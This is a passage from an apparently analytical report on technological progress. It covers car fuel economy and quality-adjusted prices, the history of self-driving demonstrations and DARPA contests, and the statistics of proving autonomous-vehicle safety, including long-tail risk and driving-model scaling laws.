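| 1980–1985 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 1985–1990 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 1990–1995 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1995–2000 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 2000–2005 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2005–2009 | One year only | 2.0 |

Progress was fastest before 1985 and slowest in the late 1990s. It then picked up slightly, so neither series shows a slowdown beginning in 2000. Knittel's estimates for light trucks also rose, from 1.6% a year in the 1990s to about 2% a year between 2000 and 2006. The two series differ for the late 1980s, probably because cars were getting better at turning power into acceleration, which only MacKenzie's equation accounts for.

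A different method gives a similar result for the longer periods. Using An and DeCicco's index of performance, size and fuel economy, MacKenzie found that cars improved by 4.2% a year in 1977–1990 and 2.3% a year in 1990–2005. The index shows this slowdown even though it assumes that a car with 10% more room must lose 10% of its fuel economy, which the regressions contradict.

### Quality-adjusted prices since 1906

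The fuel studies do not cover the first seventy years of the car industry. For that period, economists have used prices. A hedonic regression relates a car's price to its attributes and year, so the year term shows how the price changed for a car of constant quality.

For *Quality-Adjusted Prices for the American Automobile Industry* (1996), Raff and Trajtenberg collected more than 11,000 prices and specifications from the trade press, at two-year intervals between 1906 and 1940. They controlled for size, engine power and the design of systems such as the brakes and clutch. After adjusting for inflation, the price of a car of constant quality fell by about 5% a year, or by half every thirteen years. In 1993 dollars, the average car cost $52,640 in 1906, and one of the same quality cost $8,107 in 1940. They attributed roughly 60% of the fall to cheaper manufacturing and 40% to better cars,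 but warned that the division was crude.

Most of the fall came before 1918. Raff and Trajtenberg's index drops by about 11% a year from 1906 to 1918, roughly half the rate at which personal computers got cheaper in the 1980s, and by less than 2% a year from 1918 to 1940. The index probably understates the early progress, because they had no sales figures and counted every model equally. Ford's Model T therefore had little influence on it despite its huge share of the market. In some early years, Ford charged about 40% less than the attributes of its cars would predict.

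Raff and Trajtenberg extended the record to 1983 by joining their index to Robert Gordon's postwar one. Relative to consumer prices, the joined series falls by about 1.5% a year between 1950 and 1970 and hardly changes between 1970 and 1983. This fits the slowdown that Gordon dates to 1970, but the pace had already slowed much more after 1918.

The flat stretch after 1970 is also doubtful evidence of stagnation, because it overlaps with some of the fastest improvements in fuel economy. Carmakers shrank their cars in the late 1970s, and a hedonic index treats a smaller car as a worse one. Raff and Trajtenberg acknowledge this problem in the period they studied. When a manufacturer introduces a small, cheap model, people who could not previously afford a car gain a great deal, but the index may hardly move.

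### What the improvements were worth to buyers

A large engineering gain can matter little to car buyers. In *The Evolution of Market Power in the US Automobile Industry*, Grieco, Murry and Yurukoglu (2023) used buyers' choices to estimate how much they would pay for more power, more room or better fuel economy. They combined sales, prices and attributes for 9,694 combinations of model and year between 1980 and 2018 with surveys of buyers, which included their second choice of car.

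Some improvements, such as better electronics and safety equipment, do not appear in standard data. To value them, Grieco and colleagues used the market shares of models that stayed on sale from one year to the next. They found that consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay, rose by about $8,000 per household over the whole period. Better cars and cheaper production accounted for most of the increase. Removing the growth in import competition from the model changed the result much less.

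This is good evidence against the idea that carmakers ran out of improvements people wanted. It is weaker evidence on whether improvements became less valuable, because a 38-year total does not show whether a later improvement was worth less than an earlier one of the same size. Gains in acceleration may well have become less valuable. MacKenzie found that acceleration times fell across the whole market but seemed to be approaching a floor, like progress near the top of an S-curve. As with travel speeds, each further gain also saves the driver less time.

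### Fuel economy since 2004

None of the regressions on fuel use extends beyond 2009, so only unadjusted figures are available for later years. The US environmental regulator, EPA (2026), reports that the average new vehicle went 41% further on a gallon in 2024 than in 2004, a gain of 1.7% a year. Average weight and horsepower also rose over those years, and buyers kept switching to SUVs. The underlying technology must therefore have improved faster than 1.7% a year, but estimating how much faster would require repeating the regressions with newer data.

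The average now includes cars that run partly or wholly on electricity, and EPA counts that electricity as an equivalent amount of petrol. The table shows the effect of these cars separately.

| | 2019 (mpg) | 2024 (mpg) | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new vehicles | 24.9 | 27.2 | 1.8% |
| Without plug-in vehicles | 24.6 | 25.6 | 0.8% |

Excluding plug-in vehicles, fuel economy improved by about 1.6% a year between 2004 and 2019, and at roughly half that rate after that. Plug-in vehicles made up the difference, so the overall average kept rising at its old rate. This resembles Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves, and here the new technology does improve the same measure as the old one.

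The levelling off is less certain than it appears in the table. In 2024, plug-in models made up a third of the lighter SUVs that American rules class as cars, but only 2% of pickups. Leaving out plug-ins therefore gives pickups a larger share of the average, which lowers it for reasons unrelated to engines. Toyota also raised the fuel economy of its vehicles without plugs from 25.7 to 28.4 miles per gallon in five years, partly by selling more hybrids, which recover energy when they brake. Petrol engines could clearly still improve with the help of a small battery. Other companies may have made less progress because their engineers were working on electric cars, which falling battery prices had made more attractive.

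The overall gain came from replacing petrol cars with electric ones, so it does not show that electric cars themselves are becoming more efficient. Tesla's fleet, which is entirely electric, went from the equivalent of 118.0 miles per gallon in 2019 to 117.1 in 2024, as the company sold more SUVs. The average can keep rising for many years as more buyers switch to electric cars, but each buyer can make that switch only once. The conversion to miles per gallon also leaves out the energy lost when power stations generate electricity from fuel, so it understates the total energy that electric cars use.

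### Fuel prices, regulation and easy gains

Progress was fastest when petrol was expensive and the US government was tightening fuel-economy standards. The standard for cars began at 18 miles per gallon in 1978 and rose to 27.5 by 1985. It then stayed at or near that level for more than two decades, while the real price of petrol fell. If progress slowed because carmakers had less reason to save fuel, the slowdown is weak evidence that the technology was reaching its limits.

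Knittel compared yearly progress in cars with petrol prices and the fuel-economy standard. A doubling of the petrol price was associated with about 2 percentage points more progress a year, and a 10% rise in the standard with about 1 point more. Together they accounted for 60% of the variation in progress. But there were only 26 yearly observations, and prices and standards were both high or rising in the early 1980s, so their effects are hard to separate. Knittel warned against drawing strong conclusions from the results.

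MacKenzie devised a better test of the standards by comparing manufacturers that had to improve their cars to meet the next year's standard with those that already met it comfortably. If the standards sped up technical progress, the first group should have improved faster. MacKenzie found little or no sign that it did between 1978 and 2008. He did find some evidence that higher petrol prices sped up progress, mostly in the mix of cars people bought. However, the test would miss any effect the standards had on the whole industry at once, perhaps through shared suppliers.

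Watten and Anderson (2025), in *Attribute Production and Biased Technical Change in Automobiles*, reached a similar conclusion for 1995 to 2017 with a different method. They used household data to model both what buyers wanted and what carmakers could produce. Technical change improved every attribute they studied. Rising petrol prices encouraged efficiency, but growing demand for size and acceleration offset this effect. Efficiency standards had very little effect. In their model, even a subsidy for fuel-saving technology loses half its effect, because carmakers and buyers use the gain to improve other attributes.

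These studies make petrol prices a more convincing explanation for the slowdown than regulation, but prices do not explain all of it. By the late 2000s, petrol cost about as much in real terms as in the early 1980s, yet progress had recovered to only 2% a year in MacKenzie's series, half the earlier rate. Carmakers plan their models years ahead, so some of their response to higher prices may have come after 2009.

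The rest of the slowdown may be due to easy gains running out. In the early 1980s, carmakers rapidly adopted front-wheel drive, gearboxes with more speeds and a device that stops automatic transmissions from slipping at cruising speed. By 1990 nearly every car had them. A manufacturer can switch to front-wheel drive only once, and later technologies such as variable valve timing saved only a few percent of fuel. This pattern is consistent with diminishing returns, but its timing also fits the fall in petrol prices, and the studies cannot fully separate the two explanations.

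In February 2026, the EPA abolished its greenhouse-gas standards for cars, which may soon provide another test of how much standards influence technology. If they had little influence, the pace of progress should change little unless fuel prices change.

### Research effort

The economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors test for rising effort by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it, which they usually estimate from research spending and wages. If the result falls, each researcher is producing less progress.

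We found no estimate of progress per researcher for cars. Any estimate would depend heavily on how the number of researchers working on fuel efficiency changed. By MacKenzie and Heywood's estimates, potential fuel use fell by 5% a year before 1990 and 2.1% a year afterwards. If carmakers employed the same number of these researchers throughout, progress per researcher fell by 58%. If they doubled the number, it fell by 79%. If they cut the number by 58%, because cheap petrol had made efficiency less profitable, progress per researcher did not fall.

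Knittel's checks on spending do not measure research effort, because they cover the cost of the technology in each car and not the cost of developing it. Patent counts are only a partial substitute, since they measure the results of research. Total research budgets are too broad, because they also pay for styling, crash safety, electric motors and, more recently, self-driving.

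## Demonstration drives and contests before commercial service

In 1995 a computer steered a minivan across most of the United States, but Google did not send a passenger out alone in a self-driving car on public roads until 2015. The drives in between attempted very different tasks, so they are hard to treat as a single record of progress. Most tested whether a car could complete a task at all, not how reliably it could do so.

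### Following lanes by camera

Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh had a truck that drove itself on roads by 1986. In 1989, according to the journalist Dave Roos, its researchers tested a program called ALVINN in a converted army ambulance. ALVINN was a neural network, a kind of program that learns from examples. It learned to steer from camera images of the road and a human driver's steering. The university's next vehicle, a Humvee from 1990, could reach 70 miles per hour on roads but only 6 on rough ground, according to Wikipedia.

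Ernst Dickmanns and colleagues at the military university in Munich also relied on cameras. Their software predicted where lane edges and other vehicles would appear in the next image, looked for them there, and used any error to correct its estimates of their positions. Searching only small parts of each image made the task manageable for the computers of the time.

In 1991, on a Fiat test site near Turin, a seven-ton Daimler-Benz van with this software kept to its lane and followed another car at up to 37 miles per hour, stopping when the car stopped. Three years later, two Mercedes saloons drove with guests aboard in ordinary traffic on a three-lane motorway near Paris, at up to 81 miles per hour. They could also change lanes once the safety driver approved the manoeuvre by switching on the indicator. These drives covered well over 600 miles, but Dickmanns (2015) acknowledges in *Contributions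 to Visual Autonomous Driving* that such manoeuvres worked only in favourable light and surroundings.

In November 1995 one of these cars drove from Munich to Odense in Denmark. The system controlled steering and speed for about 1,000 miles, roughly 95% of the distance on which the team tried it, and its longest stretch without interruption was about 100 miles. It reached 112 miles per hour on an empty stretch of autobahn, but at that speed the safety driver had to watch for distant obstacles, according to *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, a summary on Dickmanns's website. The safety driver also decided when to make each of the 400 or so lane changes, because the system did not monitor the road behind. The system could not handle roadworks, because German road crews paint yellow lines that override the white ones and the car's cameras worked in black and white.

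Carnegie Mellon's best-known trip, "No Hands Across America", took place in July of the same year. Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a Pontiac minivan with one camera and one computer. A program called RALPH steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%, according to Jochem's account in Crowe's *Back to the Future* (2015). The program only steered, and the researchers worked the accelerator and brake, as the Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5* confirms.

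Pomerleau had written RALPH to replace ALVINN, which took too long to train and performed too poorly on unfamiliar roads. RALPH found the middle of the lane from any feature that ran along the road, including painted lines, ruts and oil stains. Fresh tarmac without markings, low sun and shadows still forced the researchers to take the wheel, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015).

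On SAE's scale, the minivan would be Level 1 because its computer only steered, while the Mercedes was closer to Level 2. The American 98% is therefore not a better result than the German 95%.

### The DARPA contests

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, then organised three contests for vehicles with nobody inside. In March 2004 it offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started, but only eight got past the starting gate, according to AFCEA, a military electronics association. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went furthest. It travelled 7.4 miles before misjudging a hairpin bend by six inches and running off the edge of the road, as the university reported in Carnegie Mellon University's *No team finishes DARPA’s Grand Challenge, but look how far they’ve come*. (DARPA (2014) rounds this to 7.5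 miles.)

The second contest, in October 2005, covered 132 miles of similar desert. Five of the 23 vehicles finished, four of them within ten hours, and the median vehicle covered 26 miles, according to DARPA (2006). Stanley, a Volkswagen from Stanford University, won in just under seven hours, averaging 19 miles per hour.

The rules made the task easier in some ways. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team the route as a list of 2,935 points, with a speed limit and a corridor width for each section. Officials also paused slower vehicles to let faster ones pass, so no vehicle had to handle another moving vehicle. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) explains that the contest mainly tested whether a vehicle could find the road and avoid obstacles at speed. DARPA had told the teams that an ordinary pickup truck could physically complete the course, so Stanford treated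 the contest as a software problem.

Stanley's main sensors were lasers, which measure distance by timing reflected light. Unlike a 1995 camera system, they could detect a rock or a ditch without painted lines to follow. But their range was only about 25 metres, too short for racing speed, so the team combined them with a camera. The lasers identified safe ground just ahead, and the software learned its colour and texture and looked for similar ground further away. It updated this model of the road eight times a second as the terrain changed.

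In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a disused air base in California with streets, junctions and car parks. The vehicles had to obey California's traffic rules while driving among one another and about 30 cars driven by professionals. According to DARPA, each team received a map of the roads two days ahead but learned only five minutes before its vehicle set off which places it had to visit. Six of the 11 finalists completed the course of about 53 miles, three of them without human intervention. The winner, Carnegie Mellon's Boss, averaged 14 miles per hour.

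The map supplied much of the information about the road that cameras had provided in 1995, when detailed digital road maps did not exist and civilian satellite positioning was too imprecise to use them. Boss only had to find its position on the map, rather than work out the shape of the road from its sensors. It detected obstacles with a spinning unit of 64 lasers, along with radar and other sensors. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, thought this approach would suit many city streets, but warned that cars would need a way to notice when a road no longer matched its map.

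Even the winning car, Boss, came close to failing. Its software misjudged the direction of an oncoming vehicle, and the car swerved towards a concrete wall. DARPA happened to pause the race just then. When it resumed, the software calculated that there was too little room to move, and Boss turned its wheels back and forth for about a minute. Then its position estimate shifted by two centimetres, which was enough for the software to find a way out. Edwin Olson, whose MIT team also finished, later said in Tech Brew's *Our self-driving future has yet to materialize. What’s next for AV tech?*, "The autonomy was really bad. But we got there."

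### Google's drives

The contests helped lead to Google's self-driving project, which began in 2009 and hired several of the leading competitors. Google's founders set the team the goal of driving ten 100-mile routes on California's public roads without the safety driver taking over, and the team achieved this in 2010. It could retry a route until the car completed it, so the goal did not require any particular success rate.

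In October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through part of Austin, Texas, in a small Google car without a steering wheel or pedals. Google had already mapped and tested the area, and the car could not exceed 25 miles per hour. The ride was driverless, but only within a very small operating domain.

Perception also changed in these years. Boss classified an object as a vehicle only if it had recently moved and was in a lane or a car park, so it waited just as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car. Neural networks, which became much better at recognising images after 2012, can distinguish a barrel from a car by its appearance. ALVINN had also been a neural network, but by the 2010s researchers had far more computing power and many more labelled images for training.

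### Whether progress was steady

The table compares the main drives and contests, and adds a trip from San Francisco to New York by the car-parts company Delphi.

| Year | Place | The system controlled | Humans | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Test site, Turin | Steering and speed | Supervised | Up to 37 mph |
| 1994 | Motorways near Paris | Steering and speed | Supervised, approved lane changes | Up to 81 mph |
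| 1995 | Pittsburgh to San Diego | Steering | Controlled speed, took over when needed | 98% of 2,849 miles |
| 1995 | Munich to Odense | Steering and speed | Chose lane changes, took over when needed | 95% of the distance tried |
| 2004 | Desert | Everything | Remote stop only | Best vehicle went 7.4 of 142 miles |
| 2005 | Desert | Everything | Remote stop only | 5 of 23 finished 132 miles |
| 2007 | Streets of an air base | Everything | Remote stop, some interventions | 6 of 11 finished 53 miles |
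| 2015 | San Francisco to New York | Steering and speed | Supervised, took over when needed | 99% of 3,400 miles |
| 2015 | Part of Austin | Everything | Passenger only | Completed the ride |

Vehicles covered much shorter distances in 2004 than in 1995 because of a much harder task rather than worse technology. The desert had no lane markings, and a vehicle's first serious mistake usually ended its run. In 1995, a human could correct each mistake and hand control back to the computer. Under the desert rules, the Mercedes would have got no further than about 100 miles on its best stretch of motorway.

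The long highway trips are easier to compare, but they do not give a clear rate of progress either. Between the American trip of 1995 and Delphi's in 2015, the share of the distance that humans drove fell from 1.8% to about 1%, or only 3% a year. Between the German trip and Delphi's, it fell from 5% to 1%, or about 8% a year. The second comparison is fairer because both systems controlled speed as well as steering, but the roads and traffic were different. These shares also do not show how many times a human had to step in, since fifty miles of human driving could mean one long stretch of roadworks or hundreds of brief corrections.

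The desert contests give the best comparison because the task hardly changed. The best distance rose from 7.4 miles to at least 132 in 19 months. It rose this fast partly because the 2004 result was so poor. Stanford's team, formed in July 2004, drove the first 8.5 miles of the 2004 course on its first attempt that December. Researchers also had less than two years to prepare for the 2004 contest, so the early improvement probably came from fixing basic faults.

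Progress in these demonstrations was therefore quick in the early 1990s, slower for almost a decade after 1995, and quick again from 2004. Computing power explains part of the first burst. In the mid-1990s, Dickmanns switched to processors about ten times as powerful and needed only a fifth as many for the same performance. But computers kept improving after 1995, so computing power cannot explain the slower years. A lack of funding is a better explanation. According to Roos, Daimler lost interest in Dickmanns's work and cut its funding. Pomerleau and Jochem had no main sponsor and sold T-shirts to pay for food and hotels.

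Later projects took far more effort. Pomerleau and Jochem built their system in about four months for less than $20,000. Stanford's team for the 2005 race had about 50 members, and 194 other teams applied to compete. DARPA spent $7.8 million running that contest, in addition to the $2 million prize. Results also improved greatly, but there is no common measure of the improvement to compare with the cost. The demonstrations therefore cannot show whether each step forward took more effort than the last.

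### The demo-to-product gap

A successful demonstration proves that a system can do something under the conditions on that day. The Paris drives showed that cameras alone could guide a car in motorway traffic, and the 2005 race showed that a vehicle could cross a desert by itself. Later failures don't change either result. But a car needs to do the same thing thousands of times before anyone can sell it as a driver, and a single success is weak evidence that it can.

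Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 about a ride he took around Palo Alto in a Google car in about 2014. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close to ready. (He also places the ride around the time he joined Tesla, so his date may be a few years too early.) He now describes a "demo-to-product gap", in which a demonstration is easy but a product is very hard, especially where failure has serious consequences. His memory of one ride is poor evidence of how good Google's car was, but it shows that a flawless drive can easily mislead even a specialist.

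In July 2005, Stanley's team ran the car over the 2004 desert course, excluding the public roads, and counted six failures that would have ended a race, or at best one every 24 miles. A car that unreliable would still complete most five-mile rides without a failure, and a passenger on one of those rides could not tell it from a much safer car.

Demonstrations can also miss problems that nobody thought to test for. Carnegie Mellon's team tested Boss on more than 250 planned driving situations, but a long endurance run revealed a two-millimetre cut in a wire that could shut down the whole car. Just before the final, a giant television screen near the start blocked Boss's satellite signals. Urmson and colleagues warned that a team can easily build a car that passes a fixed set of tests but fails in the varied conditions of real roads. They added some unscripted traffic to their own tests, but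 did not think this could guarantee safety.

Contests are more informative than private demonstrations because the organiser chooses the course and the failures are public. They can also rank competing systems. DARPA found that teams with better five-minute videos and better runs on a 200-metre test course tended to go further in the 2005 race. These short demonstrations showed which vehicles were better, but not whether any was good enough for public roads.

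The long wait after an impressive demonstration does not by itself show that progress slowed. Karpathy estimates that each tenfold reduction in failures takes about the same amount of work. If so, a car that succeeds nine times out of ten still needs several more rounds of equal work before it is safe enough to sell, and the wait can be long even if engineers work at a steady pace.

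## The mathematics of rare failures

A self-driving system can improve at a constant rate for ten years and still seem to have stalled, because the share of trips it completes rises quickly at first and then barely changes. This follows from arithmetic, and a similar calculation gives the distance a car must drive before anyone can call it safe.

### From miles between failures to completed trips

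Suppose a car fails at a constant rate, so every mile carries the same small risk whatever happened on the miles before. If m is the average distance between failures, the risk on a short stretch of x miles is about x/m. To finish a trip of d miles, the car has to get through every stretch without failing. Dividing the trip into n equal stretches gives a chance of (1 − d/(mn))^n, and as the stretches get shorter this approaches

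P(no failure in d miles) = e^(−d/m).

A car that averages 10 miles between failures completes only 37% of its 10-mile trips, because e^(−1) is 0.37. The table shows what happens if engineers then double the distance between failures every 20 months.

| Months | Miles between failures | 10-mile trips completed | Gain (percentage points) | Failed trips per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 37% | | 632 |
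| 20 | 20 | 61% | 24 | 393 |
| 40 | 40 | 78% | 17 | 221 |
| 60 | 80 | 88% | 10 | 118 |
| 80 | 160 | 94% | 6 | 61 |
| 100 | 320 | 97% | 3 | 31 |
| 120 | 640 | 98.4% | 1.5 | 16 |

The gain in completed trips shrinks from 24 points to 1.5, although the engineers did equally well in every period. The number of failed trips is a better measure of the pace, since it roughly halves each time from the third year onward. Someone who saw only the completion percentages would conclude instead that the technology had levelled off after about seven years.

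In *Where's My Self-Driving Car?* (2021), the neurologist Steven Novella compared the problem to a football field on which each ten-yard segment is twice as long as the one before, so that the last ten yards really measure 5,120. The analogy explains why people who extrapolate in a straight line underestimate how long the rest will take. Novella took it to mean that the work gets harder as a system approaches perfect safety, but in the example above it doesn't, because each halving of failures takes the same 20 months even though each percentage point takes longer than the last.

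### Averages and thresholds

Passengers can reasonably use the percentage of trips completed to judge the chance of trouble today, but it is a poor measure of whether engineers' progress is slowing. The time it takes for miles between failures to double shows that more clearly. Harm is best measured by failures per mile, which is how Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, publishes its crash rates.

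A car becomes useful without a driver only when its failure rate falls below some threshold, and none of these measures shows directly when that happens. After ten years, the car in the example completes 98.4% of its trips, but a commuter who takes 500 ten-mile trips a year would still have about eight failures a year. If any of them could cause a crash, the commuter has to watch the road on every trip, as in the first year.

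American vehicles were in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles in 2022, according to figures that Waymo cites. If a failure in the example means a mistake that would cause such a crash, the car needs almost nine more doublings to match human drivers, which would take nearly 15 years. The share of trips completed would rise by only about 1.5 percentage points in that time, but the technology's main benefit would not arrive until the end.

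The writer alyssavance made a similar distinction on the forum LessWrong, between tasks where 99.9% is practically perfect and tasks, such as operating heavy machinery, where it is nowhere near. The threshold for driving is also partly a public judgement. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, argues that causing less harm than human drivers on average is only the starting point for acceptance. (Philip Koopman is an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years.)

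Companies can pass the threshold sooner by choosing where to drive. The formula assumes that every mile is equally risky, but risk varies across real roads. A car that fails once in 1,000 miles on easy roads and once in 10 on hard ones would complete 99% of 10-mile trips on the easy roads and 37% on the hard ones. If the distance between failures doubled every 20 months, the car would take eleven years to become as reliable on the hard roads as it already is on the easy ones. A company that limits its cars to easy roads could therefore start a driverless service about a decade before a company with the same technology that waits until its cars can drive everywhere.

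### How far a car must drive to prove its safety

Let r be the highest failure rate that a regulator would accept, in failures per mile. A car that fails exactly that often has a chance of e^(−rn) of driving n miles without a failure. Once n is large enough to bring that chance down to 5%, a spotless record gives the regulator 95% confidence that the true rate is below r:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r.

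American roads had 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, according to NHTSA. With that rate rounded to 1.2, a self-driving car would have to drive 250 million miles (3 ÷ 0.000000012) without a death.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, made this calculation well known. Using the 2013 death rate, they got 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. They also calculated how far a car would have to drive to measure its failure rate to within 20%. That takes about 96 failures, because the relative uncertainty in a count shrinks only with the square root of the count. The table gives both distances for three kinds of event. The distances for injuries and crashes are calculated from their formulas.

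| Event | US rate per 100 million miles, 2013 | Failure-free miles to show a rate below this | Miles to measure this rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

A fleet can therefore measure its crash rate long before it can measure its death rate. The distance required also grows as the failure rate falls, so a fleet of constant size needs ten times as long to confirm a rate ten times lower. Even if engineers can keep halving the failure rate with the same effort, each halving will be harder to prove than the last.

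Cars that are safer than the benchmark can also fail the failure-free test. A car twice as safe has only a 22% chance of driving 250 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. If one death occurs, the distance needed for the same confidence rises to about 395 million miles.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, nearly always with someone ready to take over. Waymo's cars had driven about 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, according to Waymo (2026), and 271.3 million by the end of June. The fleet now drives more miles in a week than Google's cars had driven in six years.

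Waymo has driven more than 250 million miles but has not yet met the test. The calculation assumes no deaths, and Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately from those that cause serious injuries because, it says, its mileage is still too small to show a statistically significant difference in deaths. The required distance has also changed, to 294 million miles at the rate for the first half of 2026 of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles. That rate is a national average that includes motorways, whereas Waymo's published comparison covers only city streets.

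Miles driven by an old software version are evidence about a new one only if the update made nothing worse. Waymo combines the miles of all its versions because separating them would leave too few for a comparison. Combining them is reasonable for judging the service's past effect on safety, but it gives less assurance about the latest version.

Kalra and Paddock assumed that nothing was known about the car's safety before the test, which no real developer would accept. A reliability researcher who took part in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion among safety engineers, had reworked the problem with colleagues to ask how much a record of safe driving adds to people's existing confidence in the car. They considered this more realistic, but still found strong claims hard to prove, and the answer depended heavily on how confident people were at the start.

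Simulation is one source of such confidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers in each with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars avoid typical human mistakes, but little evidence about mistakes that only a computer would make, because crashes between human drivers don't include any.

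### The long tail

So far the engineers have doubled the distance between failures on schedule. Koopman doubts they can keep doing so. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he argued that companies might never reach acceptable safety by driving until something fails, fixing it and driving on. "Heavy tail" is another term for the long tail.

Suppose engineers fix difficult situations one at a time, starting with the most common. With a light tail, each situation might cause half as many failures as the one before. With a heavy tail, the second might cause a quarter as many as the first, the third a ninth as many, and the kth 1/k² as many.

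| Situations fixed | Risk left, light tail | Risk left, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| 100 | Practically none | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | Practically none | 0.06% |

The heavy-tailed system improves faster at first, but its tenth fix removes about 10% of the remaining risk and its hundredth only 1%, whereas every fix to the light-tailed system removes half. Engineers also have to find each problem before they can fix it, and the hundredth most common situation occurs 10,000 times less often than the most common one.

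After n miles, a fleet has probably met most situations that occur more than once in n miles and few of those that are rarer. If the frequency of the kth most common situation is proportional to 1/k², the number of situations the fleet has met grows as √n, and the failure rate falls as 1/√n. Halving the failure rate then takes four times the total distance. More generally, if frequency is proportional to k^(−a), with a greater than 1, the failure rate falls as n^(−(1 − 1/a)). As a approaches 1, extra driving does almost nothing to lower the failure rate, which is a mathematical version of Koopman's ceiling.

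In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman added that a rare situation can consist entirely of familiar things. If a pedestrian is leaning on the fixed pole of a stop sign, a car should stop, wait for the pedestrian to cross, and then drive on. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but they combine in too many ways to collect examples of them all. Koopman also warned that retraining sometimes fails, and cited a school district that tried without success to help Waymo teach its cars to stop for school buses.

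*What's Hard About Long Tails?* goes further and concludes that repeated fixing will never bring the failure rate close to zero, because each problem is different and patching one does not fix the others. A heavy tail alone doesn't imply this. In the table, the risk falls below any chosen level if engineers keep fixing problems, though each reduction takes more work than the last. The risk would stay above some level permanently only if something else were also true, such as new situations appearing as fast as engineers can fix old ones. Koopman argues that the world keeps changing, but nobody has measured how much risk the changes add.

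Human drivers also meet situations they have never seen, so a driverless car only has to handle enough of them. Koopman agrees that this is the relevant standard, but thinks reaching it is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. Waymo replies that its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly meet pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles and drivers who run red lights. The cars' crash rates are far below those of human drivers, which would not be the case if they could not cope with such events.

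The reply is convincing for hazards that a large fleet meets every week. It is less convincing for those that occur once in a hundred million miles, which may matter most to the death rate. Waymo's cars also get help from remote staff when they are unsure. Koopman takes this as an admission that the industry cannot handle the long tail of rare situations by training alone. Remote help makes the problem smaller, because a car that recognises a strange situation no longer has to resolve it. But the car must still recognise the situation in time, and machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident about things they have not seen before.

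### Do driving models generalise?

The calculation above assumes that each rare situation is fixed separately, but modern driving systems learn from examples. Their developers hope that a system that has seen many pedestrians in many kinds of clothing will also recognise one in a costume. If they are right, each batch of training data reduces the risk in thousands of situations at once, including some that nobody has recorded.

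Researchers can test this by training models on different amounts of data and measuring their errors on scenes held back from training. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) ran the largest such study described here, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, using 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. They trained 84 models, the largest about 130 times the size of the smallest, at seven levels of compute (the amount of calculation used in training), the highest more than 100 times the lowest.

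The models received a simplified record of the previous five seconds rather than camera images. The record included the road layout, the traffic lights and the movements of nearby road users, and the models used it to predict what eight of those road users would do over the next 11 seconds. The main measure of error was cross-entropy loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to what happened.

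For each compute budget, Baniodeh and colleagues looked for the best balance between model size and the number of training examples. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.63, and the best number of examples grew as compute to the power 0.44. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. These exponents describe how to divide compute between the two and don't measure how quickly the error falls.

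The error fell along a curve of the form

L = aC^b + L∞,

where C is compute and b is negative. A power law, the first term, fitted the results much better once they added the constant L∞, an error that would remain even with unlimited compute. Some of it may reflect real unpredictability, since no model can know whether a driver ahead is about to change their mind. Baniodeh and colleagues suspected that it came mainly from the limited data, overlapping training examples and the simplified input. In either case it is not a minimum crash rate, because a careful driver can leave room for what they cannot predict.

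They also tested whether better prediction led to better driving. After a little extra training, each model drove a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time, in scenes the researchers had chosen to be varied and interesting. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as compute increased, following a similar curve that again included a constant.

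This supports the view that learned systems generalise, because the simulated scenes were not part of the training data. Another of their experiments also supports it. Models trained only on other road users could still predict the movements of Waymo's own car reasonably well, and ten miles of watching others were as useful for training as two to three miles of Waymo's own driving.

The evidence is less direct for the long tail of rare situations. Ordinary driving, such as going straight ahead, makes up most of the data, so the average error can fall while rare situations remain difficult. The simulated failures are more relevant, but they include harmless hesitation as well as collisions. Baniodeh and colleagues also warned that their range of compute was too narrow to establish a power law for driving performance. They cited a study by Zheng and others, based on 30,000 hours of driving,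 in which adding more examples of rare situations greatly improved performance. Companies can therefore do better by adding such examples than by simply collecting more ordinary driving.

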